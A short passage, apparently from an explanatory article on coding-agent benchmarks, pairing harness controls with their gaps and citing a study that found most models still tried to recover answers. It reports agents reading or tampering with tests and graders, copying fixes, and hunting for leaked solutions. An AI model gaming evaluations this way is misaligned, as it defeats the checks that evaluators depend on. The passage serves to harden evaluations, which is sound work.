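| Adding tests after the agent stops | Reading the tests in the environment | The tests may be online |
| Grading in a fresh environment | Tampering with the tests or grader | A copied fix still passes |

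The second row applies to Cursor's stricter harness, which still allowed agents to download software packages. Jain calls the network restriction a best-effort control. *Zero2Repo* also stops agents from installing the package they must build, and scans each submission for code that uses the original package. Supplying every required package in advance would let the harness block the network completely.

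Closing the leaks does not stop agents from looking for the answer. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested still tried to recover the answer in an environment where it could not leak, mainly on the hardest problems. These attempts cannot produce a copied fix, but they can use up time and tokens that the agent needs to solve the task.
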